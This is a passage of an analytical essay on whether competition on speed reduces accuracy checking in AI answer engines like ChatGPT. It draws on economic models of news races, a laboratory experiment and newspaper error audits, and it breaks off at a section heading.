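Product design can push users further toward speed. ChatGPT has offered an "Answer now" button that cuts the thinking short. A user watching the seconds pass has to decide whether to press it without knowing what the remaining work would have changed.

A visible wait might also increase trust if people take it as a sign of care. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* explains that the service shows a trace of its reasoning when users select Thinking themselves. If such displays make people more patient, a provider can run longer checks, but it could also get the same patience by showing the display and doing little checking.

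### How ChatGPT sells speed in late 2026

OpenAI has since taken automatic switching away from most paying customers too. In mid-2026 it still described GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default for all logged-in users, as "a single auto-switching system". On 14 September 2026 it retired the switch from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro, except where ChatGPT switches for safety reasons. OpenAI now warns that asking ChatGPT to "think harder" on those plans won't change the thinking level, although a phrase like that was one of the router's cues a year earlier. Business customers still have an optional setting that adds thinking automatically, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* notes that this can use up their reasoning allowance even while Instant is selected.

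ChatGPT gives Free and Go users a model called Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* gives the version as GPT-5.6, but the October release notes announced GPT-6 Luna for the same users. When GPT-5.6 came out in July, Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) described Luna as the model designed for speed, Sol as the flagship and Terra as the middle option. OpenAI calls Luna the fastest and cheapest of the three. A provider would therefore choose the same default whether it wanted to please impatient users or save money, so we can't tell from the choice which motive was stronger.

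For harder questions, free users can press a Think button, which gives Luna more time but doesn't switch to a larger model. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* introduced the button in August along with unlimited text chats, when a billion people were using ChatGPT each week. If people use the button as rarely as they used the old menu, nearly all of them will get only as much checking as the default setting provides.

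The default has become more accurate, which strengthens OpenAI's argument for it. Neowin's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT's default Instant model with better accuracy and personalization* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant in OpenAI's tests on medicine, law and finance. The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats* reports that Luna makes 62% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, and Android Authority reports 68% fewer for Sol. If those two figures come from the same test, Luna makes 38 errors and Sol makes 32 for every 100 that GPT-5.5 Instant made.

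That is a small sacrifice for speed, although The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* says smaller models are generally less reliable. The figures also compare one model with another, so they don't show how much either would gain from more searching, which matters most for recent news.

OpenAI also sells speed as a feature, as Google has done with AI Overviews. Since April 2026, ChatGPT's Fast answers feature has responded to common factual questions when a high-confidence answer is ready, an approach similar to the stored answers that Singh and colleagues tested at Apple. A $500-a-month plan introduced in September includes Ultrafast, a faster service for the GPT-6 Astra model in ChatGPT's work and coding tools.

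### A break-even calculation

None of these sources gives the share of sessions a provider loses for each second added to an answer. A calculation with invented figures can still show which quantities matter. Suppose an engine has a million sessions a day, with one question in each. A check halves its error rate from 8% to 4% and adds 3 seconds, as in the faster case of the earlier example based on Epoch AI's ratios. Suppose also that the provider loses 1% of sessions for each added second.

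The check then loses 30,000 sessions a day and avoids about 40,000 errors. It pays for itself in sessions if each avoided error would have cost the engine at least 0.75 of a future session. But only errors that users notice can drive them away. If they notice one in ten, each noticed error must cost the engine 7.5 sessions, roughly a user who visits once a week less often for two months. In general, the number of sessions a noticed error must cost is

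(loss per second × seconds added) ÷ (reduction in error rate × share of errors noticed).

With the same error reduction and one error in ten noticed, the break-even point varies widely:

| Sessions lost per added second | Check adds 3 seconds | Check adds 15 seconds |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 3.75 | 18.75 |
| 1% | 7.5 | 37.5 |
| 2% | 15 | 75 |

A good router makes a slow check much easier to justify. Suppose it picks out the 10% of questions that contain half of the avoidable errors, and the engine runs the 15-second check only on those. At a loss of 1% of sessions per second, the engine loses 15,000 sessions and avoids 20,000 errors, which lowers the break-even point from 37.5 sessions to 7.5. When OpenAI withdrew its router, it gave up a way to use slow checks only where they were likely to help.

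The computation for checking can easily cost more than the sessions lost to delay. If a session is worth 2 cents to the provider and a check costs half a cent, which is within the range worked out earlier for a three-claim reply, the lost sessions cost $600 a day and the checks about $4,850. To justify both expenses, each noticed error would have to cost the provider about $1.36, or the value of 68 sessions. The lost sessions cost more than the checks only if a session is worth more than about 16 cents.

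A free user's session may well be worth less than that, even though OpenAI began testing advertisements on the free and Go plans in February 2026. When a Plus subscriber who visits daily cancels, OpenAI loses about 65 cents a day. These figures make it more plausible that OpenAI removed the router from free accounts to save on computing costs, and shortened thinking time for paying customers because they were impatient.

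Users have their own break-even point. The 970,000 who stay wait about 800 extra hours in total each day. If their time is worth $15 an hour, each avoided error costs them about 30 cents in waiting. That is clearly worth it for the dose of a medicine, but not for trivia. A provider that earns 2 cents a session and learns of one error in ten could reject the check in both cases, even without a competitor. A faster rival would raise the provider's loss per second of delay, because users who dislike the wait could switch to it.

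Providers can also reduce the wait that users feel without removing the check. Brutlag observed that users perceived Google's delays differently depending on how much of the page had already appeared. Since October 2026, GPT-6 in ChatGPT has been able to start answering while it continues to think or use tools, and to add further findings afterwards. If people judge the wait by the first words, the seconds in the formula fall towards zero, and the provider can run a long check without losing much to delay. But a user who reads the opening sentences and closes the window will not see what the check found.

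## Predicting whether competition will lower or raise checking

Economists who have modelled races to publish news disagree about whether competition reduces checking. A faster rival makes each second of delay more harmful to a provider, which gives the provider a reason to check less. But in some of their models a rival makes publishers more careful, and the result depends mostly on what readers can see of each publisher's work.

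### Two outlets with the same story

*The newsroom dilemma* (Pant and Trombetta, 2025) models two outlets that have the same story and must each decide whether to publish at once or check it first. One of its examples is the New York Post front page that wrongly linked two men to the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing.

The story has two possible versions, equally likely to be true. Each outlet receives a free first signal, such as a tip, which points to the true version with probability π. The outlet can immediately publish the version the signal points to, or pay for a check that always reveals the truth and publish later.

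Half of all outlets are good and half are bad. Bad outlets can't check stories. A good outlet's cost of checking varies from story to story and is equally likely to be any value between −ε and some maximum. A negative cost means the outlet would check for its own satisfaction.

An outlet's payoff is what it earns from the scoop plus its reputation, minus the cost of any check. It earns the scoop value v if it publishes first, or half of v if both outlets publish together. Its reputation is the audience's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the outlet is good. A v of 1 is therefore worth as much as moving the audience from certainty that the outlet is bad to certainty that it is good.

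The audience eventually learns which version was true. It also sees whether the outlets published at the same time or one after the other, but not how long either spent on the story.

Let σ be the probability that a good outlet checks. An outlet on its own faces no race, so v doesn't matter. If its story turns out to be wrong, the audience knows that it didn't check, and its reputation becomes

U = (1 − σ) ÷ (2 − σ).

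If the story turns out to be right, its reputation becomes

R = [σ + (1 − σ)π] ÷ [σ + (1 − σ)π + π].

A check changes the published story only when the first signal was wrong, which happens with probability 1 − π. The outlet therefore checks if the cost is no more than

(1 − π)(R − U).

This reward is small because the audience can't distinguish a checked story from a lucky guess.

When an outlet has a rival, checking reduces its payoff by an extra v/2 (half the value of a scoop) through preemption, whatever the rival does. If the rival publishes at once, the outlet gets none of a scoop it could have shared by doing the same. If the rival also checks, the outlet shares a scoop it could have had to itself by publishing at once.

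But a rival also gives the outlet a way to prove itself. Suppose the rival publishes immediately and the outlet publishes second. Only a good outlet ever checks, and only an outlet that checks publishes second, so its reputation rises to 1. If it had published immediately as well, the best it could have hoped for was that both stories were right. The audience then can't tell whether both outlets checked or neither did, and the outlet's reputation is

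T = [σ² + (1 − σ)(2 − σ)π²] ÷ [σ² + (2 − σ)²π²].

Averaging over what the rival might do, a good outlet checks if the cost is no more than

½[1 + (T − U)(σ − (2 − σ)π²)] − ½v.

### A worked case

Suppose the first signal is right 70% of the time (π = 0.7), ε is 0.1, and the highest possible cost is 2. Costs then range from −0.1 to 2, so the probability that a good outlet checks is (its cost limit + 0.1) / 2.1. The cost limit itself depends on σ, so the solution is the value of σ that satisfies both formulas.

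For an outlet on its own, that value is 5.0%. Putting σ = 0.050 back into the formulas gives R = 0.505 and U = 0.487. The cost limit is 0.3 times R − U, or about 0.0055, and (0.0055 + 0.1) ÷ 2.1 is again 0.050. Reputation hardly matters here, since an outlet that didn't care about it would still check 4.8% of the time because its cost of checking is sometimes negative.

With a rival and a scoop value of zero, the checking rate is 28.2%, more than five times the rate without a rival. At that scoop value, T = 0.448 and U = 0.418, which puts the cost limit at 0.492, and (0.492 + 0.1) ÷ 2.1 = 0.282.

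Raising v reverses the result. At v = 0.5 a good outlet with a rival checks 16.5% of the time. The advantage over a single outlet disappears near v = 0.99, and above v = 1.2 nobody checks. Pant and Trombetta prove in general that two outlets check more than a single outlet does over some range of scoop values.

Accuracy rises less than checking does, because half the outlets are bad and never check. The share of wrong stories falls from about 29% with one outlet to about 26% with two outlets and no scoop value.

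Pant and Trombetta also consider stories that differ in urgency. Some readers want to decide as soon as news breaks, even at the risk of being wrong, while others prefer to wait for a reliable report. Competition lowers checking only when enough readers are in a hurry. Pant and Trombetta expect competition to hurt coverage of terrorist attacks, for example, and to help investigations such as the 2017 reporting on sexual abuse in Hollywood.

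In the same version of the model, a better first signal makes outlets check less. The audience credits a correct story more to the easy early information, so an outlet gains less by checking. If most readers are patient, they can end up worse off. The drop in checking could be small, however. In the worked case with v = 0, raising π from 0.7 to 0.9 lowers checking only from 28.2% to 28.1%.

### What the audience has to see

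The rival helps only because the audience can see who published second. Pant and Trombetta test this by changing what the audience sees, and derive two corollaries.

In the first case, the audience sees neither the timing nor the order of publication. A careful outlet can no longer stand out from its rival, so its cost limit is v/2 lower than a single outlet's. Competition therefore lowers checking whenever v is above zero.

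In the second case, the audience sees exactly when each outlet published. Publishing later now proves that an outlet checked, so a single outlet doesn't need a rival for comparison. Its cost limit rises to 1 − U, and adding a rival again lowers it by v/2. Outlets check more than in the first case, but competition still reduces checking.

The same values as before give these probabilities that a good outlet checks:

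| What the audience sees | One outlet | Two outlets, v = 0 | Two outlets, v = 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither timing nor order | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Order only | 5.0% | 28.2% | 16.5% |
| Exact timing | 33.3% | 33.3% | 19.2% |

When the audience sees nothing, even a small scoop value greatly reduces checking, which falls to 2.5% at v = 0.1 and stops at v = 0.2. In this example, what the audience can see affects checking more than whether there is a rival.

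Pant and Trombetta consider both extremes unrealistic for newspapers. They argue that if readers had no idea who published first, an outlet would gain nothing from being first. And readers who know when a story appeared still don't know how much work went into it.

The model also doesn't let an outlet wait without checking. Pant and Trombetta show that outlets wouldn't choose to if v is high enough and the audience holds suitable beliefs. But if v is low, a bad outlet could try to pass for a good one by publishing late.

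### Why a publisher skips checks even without a rival

Shahanaghi (2022), in *Competition and Errors in Breaking News*, finds that competition makes errors worse but isn't their only cause. In the model, each publisher hears a story that may be false. It can wait for confirmation, for example from a police contact, or report without it, which Shahanaghi calls faking. Confirmation can arrive at any moment if the story is true, but never comes if it is false.

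A publisher earns kα from a true report, where k is the audience the report would attract if everyone believed it and α is the report's credibility. It earns kα − β from a false report, where β is the penalty once people discover the error. A publisher that never reports earns nothing.

If readers completely trusted a publisher with no rivals, with k = 1 and β = 0.4, it would earn 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 from a false report. The publisher would therefore report without confirmation, since waiting earns nothing when a story is false. Readers understand this and trust it less, so its credibility falls until a false report earns zero, at α = β/k = 0.4. The publisher then has confirmation for only 40% of its reports. When the story is equally likely to be true or false, 30% of its reports would be wrong.

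If β is at least as large as k, the temptation disappears and a publisher without rivals always waits for confirmation.

Such a publisher would be better off if it could bind itself to wait. Readers would then trust it fully, and it would earn 1 from each true story instead of 0.4. It would lose nothing on false stories, because its reports on them already earned zero. Shahanaghi proves that a single publisher that could bind itself this way would always choose to tell the truth. Without a binding commitment, readers can't believe a promise to wait, because they have to judge a report before they can know whether anyone confirmed it, and once they trust the publisher, it gains by skipping the check.

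Competition raises the penalty needed to make publishers wait for confirmation. Suppose two publishers think a story is 70% likely to be true, and only the first report earns anything. If β is the penalty for publishing a false story, publishing now earns 1 − 0.3β on average. If both wait for confirmation, each has an even chance of getting it first, so waiting earns 0.7 ÷ 2 = 0.35. Waiting is better only if β is at least 2.17, whereas a penalty of 1 is enough without a rival. With five publishers, the minimum penalty rises to 2.87. With two publishers and a story that is 90% likely to be true, it is 5.5. Penalties are therefore least effective at preventing errors in plausible stories, because a publisher sees little chance of being penalized.

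Competition has a built-in partial remedy. When publishers fear preemption, they fake less over time, so readers trust slower reports more, which offsets the risk of waiting. Adding another publisher lowers credibility at first but can raise it later, because another competitor's silence suggests that the story may be false. Publishers that can confirm stories faster are also more credible.

### How one report triggers others

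When one publisher reports a story, the others learn from it. Suppose they think the story is 50% likely to be true, and a competitor then reports it with a credibility of 0.4. There is a 40% chance that the competitor had confirmation, which would make the story certain, and a 60% chance that its report adds no information. The others should now put the probability at 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%.

With a penalty of 0.4, the expected loss from publishing without confirmation has fallen from 0.20 to 0.12. This can cause what Shahanaghi calls a copycat effect, a sudden increase in unconfirmed reports just after the first one. Readers then see several publishers agreeing, though perhaps none has confirmed anything.

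The effect occurs only if later reports still attract readers. If the first report takes the whole audience, other outlets have no reason to copy it, and in Shahanaghi's model they wait for confirmation. A rule that only removed the reward for being first could therefore leave copying as profitable as before.

### Why the models disagree

Pant and Trombetta trace their disagreement with Shahanaghi to several differences in design. In their model, an outlet builds a reputation for being the kind that checks, and the order of publication is evidence of that. In Shahanaghi's model, the later penalty depends only on whether the story was false, so a rival introduces preemption and copying but gives a publisher no new way to prove that it is careful.

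*Scandals, Media Competition and Political Accountability* (Andreottola and de Moragas, 2020) also finds that competition lowers checking. In its model, outlets receive a rumour about a politician and can publish it or check it, but an outlet that checks earns nothing if another publishes first. An outlet with no rivals always checks, and each added rival makes checking less likely. Rivals also weaken the penalty for error. An outlet that publishes a false scandal loses its share of the future market, and that share is smaller when there are more outlets.

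According to Pant and Trombetta's summary of the 2025 version, a single outlet has no reason to check because it keeps the whole audience anyway. Adding a second outlet therefore raises checking, but adding more lowers it unless readers choose to wait for better information. Comparisons with a monopoly thus depend heavily on whether the monopolist can lose its audience. For answer engines, it is more useful to compare strong and weak competition on speed.

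### A laboratory test with visible accuracy

*Reducing misinformation on social media* (Rentschler and Samad, 2026) tested a related idea with students at Utah State University. One student, the sender, chose how likely a message was to be true, from 50% to 100%, and paid more for higher accuracy. Another student, the receiver, saw the message and its accuracy, and chose whether to endorse it. Endorsing a true message earned the receiver $10, and endorsing a false one cost the receiver $10. The sender earned $10 from any endorsement, even of a false message.

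In a second version, two senders competed for one endorsement. In a third, a single sender faced a fact-checker that examined a quarter of messages at random and deleted the false ones it found. A fourth combined both changes.

*Reducing Misinformation on Social Media* (Samad and Rentschler, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports results for 201 students. Senders chose an average accuracy of 73.9% when there was one sender and 80.9% when there were two. With one sender and a fact-checker, the average was 75.5%, which was not a statistically significant change from one sender alone. Raising accuracy from 73.9% to 80.9% would have increased a sender's cost by about two-thirds, from $2.28 to $3.82.

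Average accuracy was 78.9% with two senders and a fact-checker. Both versions of the paper suggest that fact-checking weakened the effect of competition, but the 2023 version notes that the difference from 80.9% was not statistically significant. This is too little evidence to justify avoiding outside checks in a competitive market.

The experiment is good evidence that competition can raise spending on accuracy when customers can see accuracy. With one sender, receivers endorsed 12% of messages marked as 50% accurate, 44% of those marked 60%, and 90% of those marked 70%, so senders had a reason to pay for higher accuracy. They also didn't have to choose between accuracy and speed, because more accurate messages took no longer to arrive. Users of answer engines, by contrast, notice the wait but get no accuracy figure with the answer.

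### Applying the models to answer engines

None of these studies of news markets covers answer engines, so applying them to ChatGPT or Gemini is inference. The inference depends on how many people compare engines, how much of the checking they can see, and whether engines make the same mistakes.

People who use several engines could in principle reward the more careful one. Panova (2026), in *Media market structure and confirmatory news*, studies outlets that try to look competent by repeating what readers already expect. Competition helps keep reporting informative when readers use several outlets, but it can make reporting less informative when they choose only the outlet that looks best (single-homing), especially if they had no strong expectation to begin with. Panova cites data on Italian newspapers from 1992 to 2006, in which the average share of a paper's readers who read no other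 paper ranged from 25% to 62%.

The evidence is mixed on whether people compare chatbots. PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With* reports that people mostly meet AI through one main product, which makes them less likely to compare. Inflection AI's *Who's Actually Using Chatbots in 2026?* (2026), a company survey, found that respondents had used an average of 4.2 chatbots, but the median number used daily was one. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* (2026) quotes an analyst who sees people choosing different products for different tasks. It also cites an estimate that ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini took nearly 90% of the time spent in AI assistant apps in early 2026.

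Whether people put the same question to two apps matters more for checking than how many apps they have on their phones. Someone who uses one chatbot for coding and another for news is still single-homing for news.

Single-homing also reduces the pressure to answer quickly. A user who never tries another engine doesn't know that a rival is faster, so the provider risks less by taking longer. In the terms of Pant and Trombetta's model, single-homing lowers v as well as hiding which providers are careful. The lower v makes single-homing less harmful than it first appears, but it doesn't give the provider a reason to check.

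Answer engines seem closest to the top row of the table because their checking is hidden. Users don't see which engine covered an event first, and can't tell whether a correct answer was checked or just lucky. Pant and Trombetta doubted that a race could exist under those conditions, because nobody would reward the winner. A race between answer engines is still possible because users notice the wait, and some will leave for a faster product. A provider can therefore lose users by checking and get no credit for it.

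The bottom row applies only if a later answer proves that the engine checked. Users can see how long an answer took, but response time is poor evidence of checking, so it isn't enough to put engines in that row.

Another difference is that the urgency of a newspaper report depends on the story, while people may expect an answer engine to reply to any question in seconds because it normally does. They may expect this even when they could wait for a better reply, such as when asking about the history of a treaty. If so, competition on speed could lower checking on subjects that newspapers would have time to investigate.

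In Shahanaghi's model, hidden errors reduce β, the expected penalty for an error. If the penalty for an exposed error is 2 but users notice only one error in ten, β is 0.2. With k = 1, a provider without rivals would then have a credibility of only 0.2. This assumes users know how little the provider checks. If they trust the engine more than they should, the provider avoids even the loss of credibility that restrains Shahanaghi's publishers.

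Answer engines also differ from these publishers because their providers set rules for millions of questions at once, whereas an editor decides whether to check a particular story. Nobody at OpenAI considered the Caracas raid and chose to skip a search, so "faking" is a misleading word for what engines do. The incentive still applies to the people who write the rules.

How users pay also affects whether competition lowers or raises checking. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) models AI providers that charge for the computation behind each answer. In one example, a provider can reach 70% accuracy at a cost of $0.25 or 90% at a cost of $1, and it charges users 25% more than its costs. The cheaper setting does more good overall, but the provider earns about 6 cents from it and 25 cents from the expensive one. Users prefer this provider to its rival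 either way, so it chooses the expensive setting. When answers are free or covered by a flat monthly fee, extra computation reduces the provider's profit, so the provider has an incentive to use less. Some of the shortage of checking in consumer products therefore probably comes from pricing, and would remain even if rivals slowed down.

Comparing engines is less useful, even to people who try it, when the engines share sources. Suppose two engines don't check their answers, and each is wrong 30% of the time on a question with two possible answers. If they draw on independent sources, both are wrong 9% of the time. When the first engine is wrong, a user who asks both will see them disagree 70% of the time. If both engines rely on the same news report, both are wrong 30% of the time and they never disagree. When the report is wrong, the user gets the same false answer twice and has more confidence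 in it.

The copycat effect makes this more likely. Engines don't have access to one another's private answers, but they can use the same newspapers as sources. If one outlet publishes an unconfirmed claim and ten others repeat it, two engines may each find several pages that agree. An engine will treat the claim as well supported if it counts those pages without tracing them back to the single original report.

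Together, the models suggest that competition on speed lowers checking in ordinary consumer answers, because users notice delay but can't see whether an answer was checked. Competition could raise checking where customers compare accuracy before they choose, as a company might when it tests several engines on its own questions. The models predict the direction of these effects much better than their size. The percentages in the worked case come from invented values, and no provider has published an estimate of v or β.

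### Three levers

The formulas contain three things that a regulator, a customer or a provider could try to change.

One way to raise checking is to lower v, the reward for being first or fastest. In Pant and Trombetta's model, each reduction in v raises the highest cost a good outlet will accept for a check by half the size of the reduction. When the audience can see who published second, cutting v from 0.5 to zero raises checking from 16.5% to 28.2%. When it can't, the same cut raises checking from zero to 5.0%, the level for an outlet with no rival. Lowering v can remove the harm done by the race, but it doesn't give a provider a positive reason to check.

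Another option is to raise β, the penalty for a false claim. For Shahanaghi's publisher without rivals, doubling β from 0.4 to 0.8 doubles credibility. With rivals, the penalty must be larger, and it must increase with the number of rivals. Since only errors that people discover carry a penalty, finding more errors has the same effect as punishing each one more heavily. If users notice one error in ten, an audit that raises the share discovered to two in ten doubles the expected penalty.

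Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, reach a compatible result for biased sources, though their model has no race. Adding a source with the opposite bias helps the audience if that source faces high enough penalties for misreporting. The new source then rarely distorts its own reports but still restrains the first source. Competition and penalties can therefore work together, but adding sources does not make up for weak penalties.

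A higher penalty also has a downside for users. In Shahanaghi's model, publishers avoid the penalty by waiting for confirmation before publishing, so readers wait longer for true stories. An answer engine facing a large β might decline to answer too often, or add so many warnings that its answers become hard to use.

The third way to increase checking is to make it credible, so that a provider can gain trust by doing it. This is the only one of the three that providers might want for themselves. In Shahanaghi's model, a publisher earns 0.4 from a true story when readers suspect it of skipping checks and 1 when they know it can't. In the table, a single outlet checks 5.0% of the time when the audience can't see it checking and 33.3% when they can.

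A provider's announcement that it checks its answers carefully isn't enough, because once users believe the announcement, the provider can save money by checking less. A provider that deliberately did what OpenAI did by mistake to ChatGPT's Extended setting would be hard to catch unless outsiders could measure how much it checks.

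## Weighing the newsroom evidence on haste and error

Newspapers make errors in a large share of their stories, and the people who notice them often blame haste. Researchers have counted these errors many times since 1936, but to find out how many errors haste adds, they would need to compare stories written quickly with stories written slowly, which they have done much less often.

### How often newspapers are wrong

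In 1936 Mitchell Charnley of the University of Minnesota clipped 1,000 items from three Minneapolis newspapers and mailed them to people named in the stories, asking what was wrong. Most later audits copied his method. The largest, published by Scott Maier in 2005, covered 4,800 articles from 14 American newspapers. Sources returned 3,287 articles and alleged at least one error in 61% of those, according to an essay on news accuracy by Stray.

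The 61% figure combines two kinds of complaint. Factual errors include wrong names, dates and quotations. Subjective errors are information that the source considers misleading even if it is technically correct, for example because the story leaves out something essential. Neue Zürcher Zeitung's *More errors in US newspapers* (2006) calls the whole 61% factual, which is a common mistake. Porlezza and Russ-Mohl explain that nearly half of the stories contained an alleged factual error, and that the figure reaches 61% only when subjective complaints are included.

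*News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) repeated the audit with five regional newspapers in each country. Sources alleged factual errors in 60% of the Swiss stories they returned and 52% of the Italian ones. But many sources never replied, and people with a complaint may be more likely to answer. The last column of this table therefore gives a range, from the error rate if none of the unreturned articles contained a factual error to the rate if all of them did.

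| Country | Articles sent | Articles returned | Returned articles with an alleged factual error | Possible share of all articles sent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | 4,800 | 3,287 | 48% | 33–65% |
| Switzerland | 1,000 | 504 | 60% | 30–80% |
| Italy | 1,000 | 154 | 52% | 8–93% |

Even on the most generous assumption, sources found factual errors in about a third of the American articles. We can learn almost nothing from the Italian figure, which Porlezza and colleagues treat as exploratory.

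Most of the mistakes were small. On a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major), sources rated the average factual error 2.5 in Switzerland and 2.8 in the United States. Sources complained most often about misquotations and wrong headlines. Swiss sources minded errors in their own names the most.

Sources also continued to trust the newspapers, rating their credibility at 5.5 out of 7 in Switzerland and 5.1 in the United States. Based on the correlations that Porlezza and colleagues report, the number of factual errors in a story explains only about 6% of the variation in American sources' ratings of the newspaper, and 3% in Switzerland. These sources had checked the story for errors, so the penalty for an error may be small even when someone notices it. But sources are unusual readers, since many want the newspaper to quote them again.

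### How far to trust the sources

Sources have their own view of what a story should say. In *Newspaper Errors*, Tillinghast (1982) examined 270 stories from two newspapers in San Jose, California. Sources had found fault with 47% of the stories. When he took their complaints to the reporters, the reporters disputed 78% of them, accepting 46% of the alleged factual errors but only 5% of the subjective ones.

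That leaves about 44 errors that both sides acknowledged. Even if each was in a different story, only 16% of the stories would contain one. Reporters have reasons to deny mistakes too, and those over 35 admitted them nearly three times as often as younger reporters, so the true rate is probably between 16% and 47%.

*Source Control and Evaluation of Newspaper Inaccuracies* (Tillinghast, 1982) describes how reporters responded to alleged errors. One reporter agreed that a $250,000 loss should have been $2.5 million. Another rejected a man's complaint that his business was a store, not a shop. In a third case, a source said that a candidate had won by 480 votes rather than 318, and the reporter replied that 318 was the count when the story was written. The same problem arises when an answer engine shows a user an early figure from a page after the figure has changed.

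The method can even make careful work look worse. Tillinghast cites a finding that sources alleged errors in 42% of stories that relied on one source and 52% of stories that relied on several. A second source lets a reporter check the first, but it also adds information the first may dislike. William Blankenburg found in an audit of two West Coast newspapers that sources were less critical of reporters they knew.

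Comparing stories with independent evidence avoids some of these problems and gives a similar result. Porlezza and colleagues describe a 2009 fact-check of 54 items in Irish newspapers that found only 25 free of errors. The sample is small, but it suggests that the high error rates in the audits do not merely reflect complaints from people who disliked their coverage.

These audits are weak evidence that newspapers have become less accurate as news has got faster. Charnley found errors in 46% of stories in 1936, and Maier's 61% is among the highest rates reported. But Blankenburg had already found 60% by 1968, before rolling television news or the web. The audits also covered different newspapers, and Charnley questioned his sources before researchers had a list of subjective errors to ask about.

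### Who blames the clock

In Maier's American audit, sources who found errors most often said the reporter hadn't understood the subject, an explanation they gave for 25.9% of the stories with errors. They blamed deadline pressure for 18.9% and pressure to beat rivals for 6.7%. The Swiss figures were 27.0%, 23.2% and 7.0%.

Sources blamed deadlines for errors about three times as often as they blamed competition for scoops. The distinction matters because a newspaper with no competitors still has deadlines, so deadline pressure isn't necessarily competitive pressure. But the sources were guessing, since they see the interview and the finished story but very little of what happens in between.

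In Tillinghast's San Jose study, sources, reporters and editors explained errors differently. Of the 89 sources who suggested a cause, 54% named haste. Reporters who admitted an error blamed their own carelessness for 68% of those errors and too little time to gather information for 41%. But when Tillinghast asked reporters about newspaper errors in general, 81% chose lack of time to get background information and 35% chose carelessness. Eight of the nine editors blamed misunderstandings between reporters and sources. Carelessness and haste are hard to tell apart, because people in a hurry make careless mistakes.

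### What happens when reporters have less time

The San Jose newspapers come closest to a controlled comparison. In 1980 the morning *Mercury* and the afternoon *News* had the same owner and shared a newsroom. Their editors told Tillinghast how much time reporters had for each story. Reporters at the *News* had less than an hour to write 86% of their stories, compared with 16% at the *Mercury*. Yet the errors that sources alleged did not vary appreciably with deadline pressure.

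Lack of time also changed what the newspapers covered. The *News* ran more stories on specialised subjects such as education and transport, and sources faulted only 32% of those, compared with nearly 63% of general news. If every subject had the same error rate at both newspapers, the mix of subjects alone would produce errors in about 46% of the *News*'s stories and 51% of the *Mercury*'s. Haste could therefore have raised the *News*'s error rate by five or six percentage points without being visible in the totals. Tillinghast's breakdown by subject also covers only 64 *Mercury* stories and 41 from the *News*, and with samples that small, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 20 points. His result makes an enormous effect of haste unlikely but does not rule out a sizeable one.

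In an earlier audit of three Californian newspapers, in 1967, Fred Berry found that reporters with more time made fewer factual errors, but that subjective errors were more common when reporters had known about the story in advance. This fits what checking can do, since an extra hour is enough to confirm a date but not to settle an argument about emphasis.

Charles Brown's 1965 audit of Oklahoma weeklies found errors in 41% of stories, the lowest rate of any major audit. Porlezza (2019), in *Accuracy in Journalism*, suggests that weeklies do better because they have more time. That may be right, but Brown's figure comes from 143 stories, so its margin of error is about 8 points either way. Sources in small towns are also more likely to know the reporter, which would make them more forgiving, based on Blankenburg's finding.

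A newspaper can fail to check a story even when it has plenty of time. Brautović, Buratović Maštrapa and John (2020), in *Accuracy in Online Media*, followed one story across 107 news websites. In February 2019 a £13.49 whisky sold by the supermarket chain Lidl won a first-round prize in its category at the World Whiskies Awards. Many websites reported that it was the best Scotch in the world. Of the 107 stories, 74 (69%) contained errors when they first appeared.

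This was not breaking news, and a call to the organisers would have settled whether the claim was true, so nobody needed to hurry. Brautović and colleagues conclude that speed played only a minor role in the errors, and that most websites made them by copying other media. All nine stories published on the first day had errors, and so did 23 of the 25 published on the second. On the third day Forbes and a Belgian website reported that the claim was false, but other outlets were still publishing it two days later.

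The 69% comes from a single light-hearted story that Brautović and colleagues chose because so many outlets had got it wrong, so it isn't a typical error rate. The story is still a good illustration of the copying that Shahanaghi's model predicts. An answer engine that searched at the end of the second day could have found 32 pages with errors and two without. If it followed the majority, another minute spent reading more of them would probably have made it more confident in the wrong answer.

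### Breaking news on British television

Researchers can compare urgent and ordinary coverage on the same television channel. Lewis and Cushion (2009), in *The Thirst to Be First*, analysed 164 hours of Sky News and BBC News 24 from 2004 to 2007, counting an item as breaking news if the channel labelled it that way. Such items made up 3% of stories on the BBC channel and 4.5% on Sky in 2004, and about 11% on both by 2007.

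Breaking items showed much less evidence of reporting. Across all items in the 2004 and 2007 samples, the channels featured 71 sources per 100 stories, compared with 20 for breaking items and 12 for the first report of a breaking story. Reporters were on location for 16% of breaking items and 36% of the rest.

Some of this is unavoidable, because the first report of an event goes out before anyone has had time to react. But follow-up reports had only 35 sources per 100 stories, about half the normal figure. In the 2004 sample, 11% of follow-ups focused on new information, while 38% repeated or clarified what viewers already knew. In July 2004 the channels ran an agency report that someone had tried to break into the cockpit of a flight from Sydney. Sky's presenter brought up a militant group's threat to attack Australia before the story collapsed about an hour later.

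Lewis and Cushion conclude that more breaking news makes journalism worse. Their figures support this conclusion about sourcing, but they did not count errors. A channel can check a fact without putting a source on screen, and many of the items labelled as breaking news were simple announcements that needed little checking. In January 2006, for example, both channels reported as breaking news that the Bank of England had left interest rates unchanged.

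Their most useful finding for this subject comes from a separate sample of 300 hours. Both channels labelled 63 of the same stories as breaking, and they reported 43 of those within three minutes of each other. Few viewers could have known or cared which was first. In the earlier models' terms, the scoop value to the audience was close to zero, yet both channels publicly promised to be first or to aim for it.

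Research at a Swedish local newspaper office helps explain why people keep racing for so little gain. Amanda Ramsälv spent several weeks there in 2018 and returned in 2024. University of Gothenburg's *More than journalistic choices behind breaking news* describes how staff got leads from automated emergency service alerts, while editors watched live figures on what people were clicking. Staff kept extending and republishing coverage of the same events, often with little chance to question the routine. Ramsälv doesn't give error rates, but if she is right about the causes, haste can persist without much pressure from a rival. A team at an AI company that watches response times on a dashboard could likewise keep shortening them out of habit.

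### Two notorious errors

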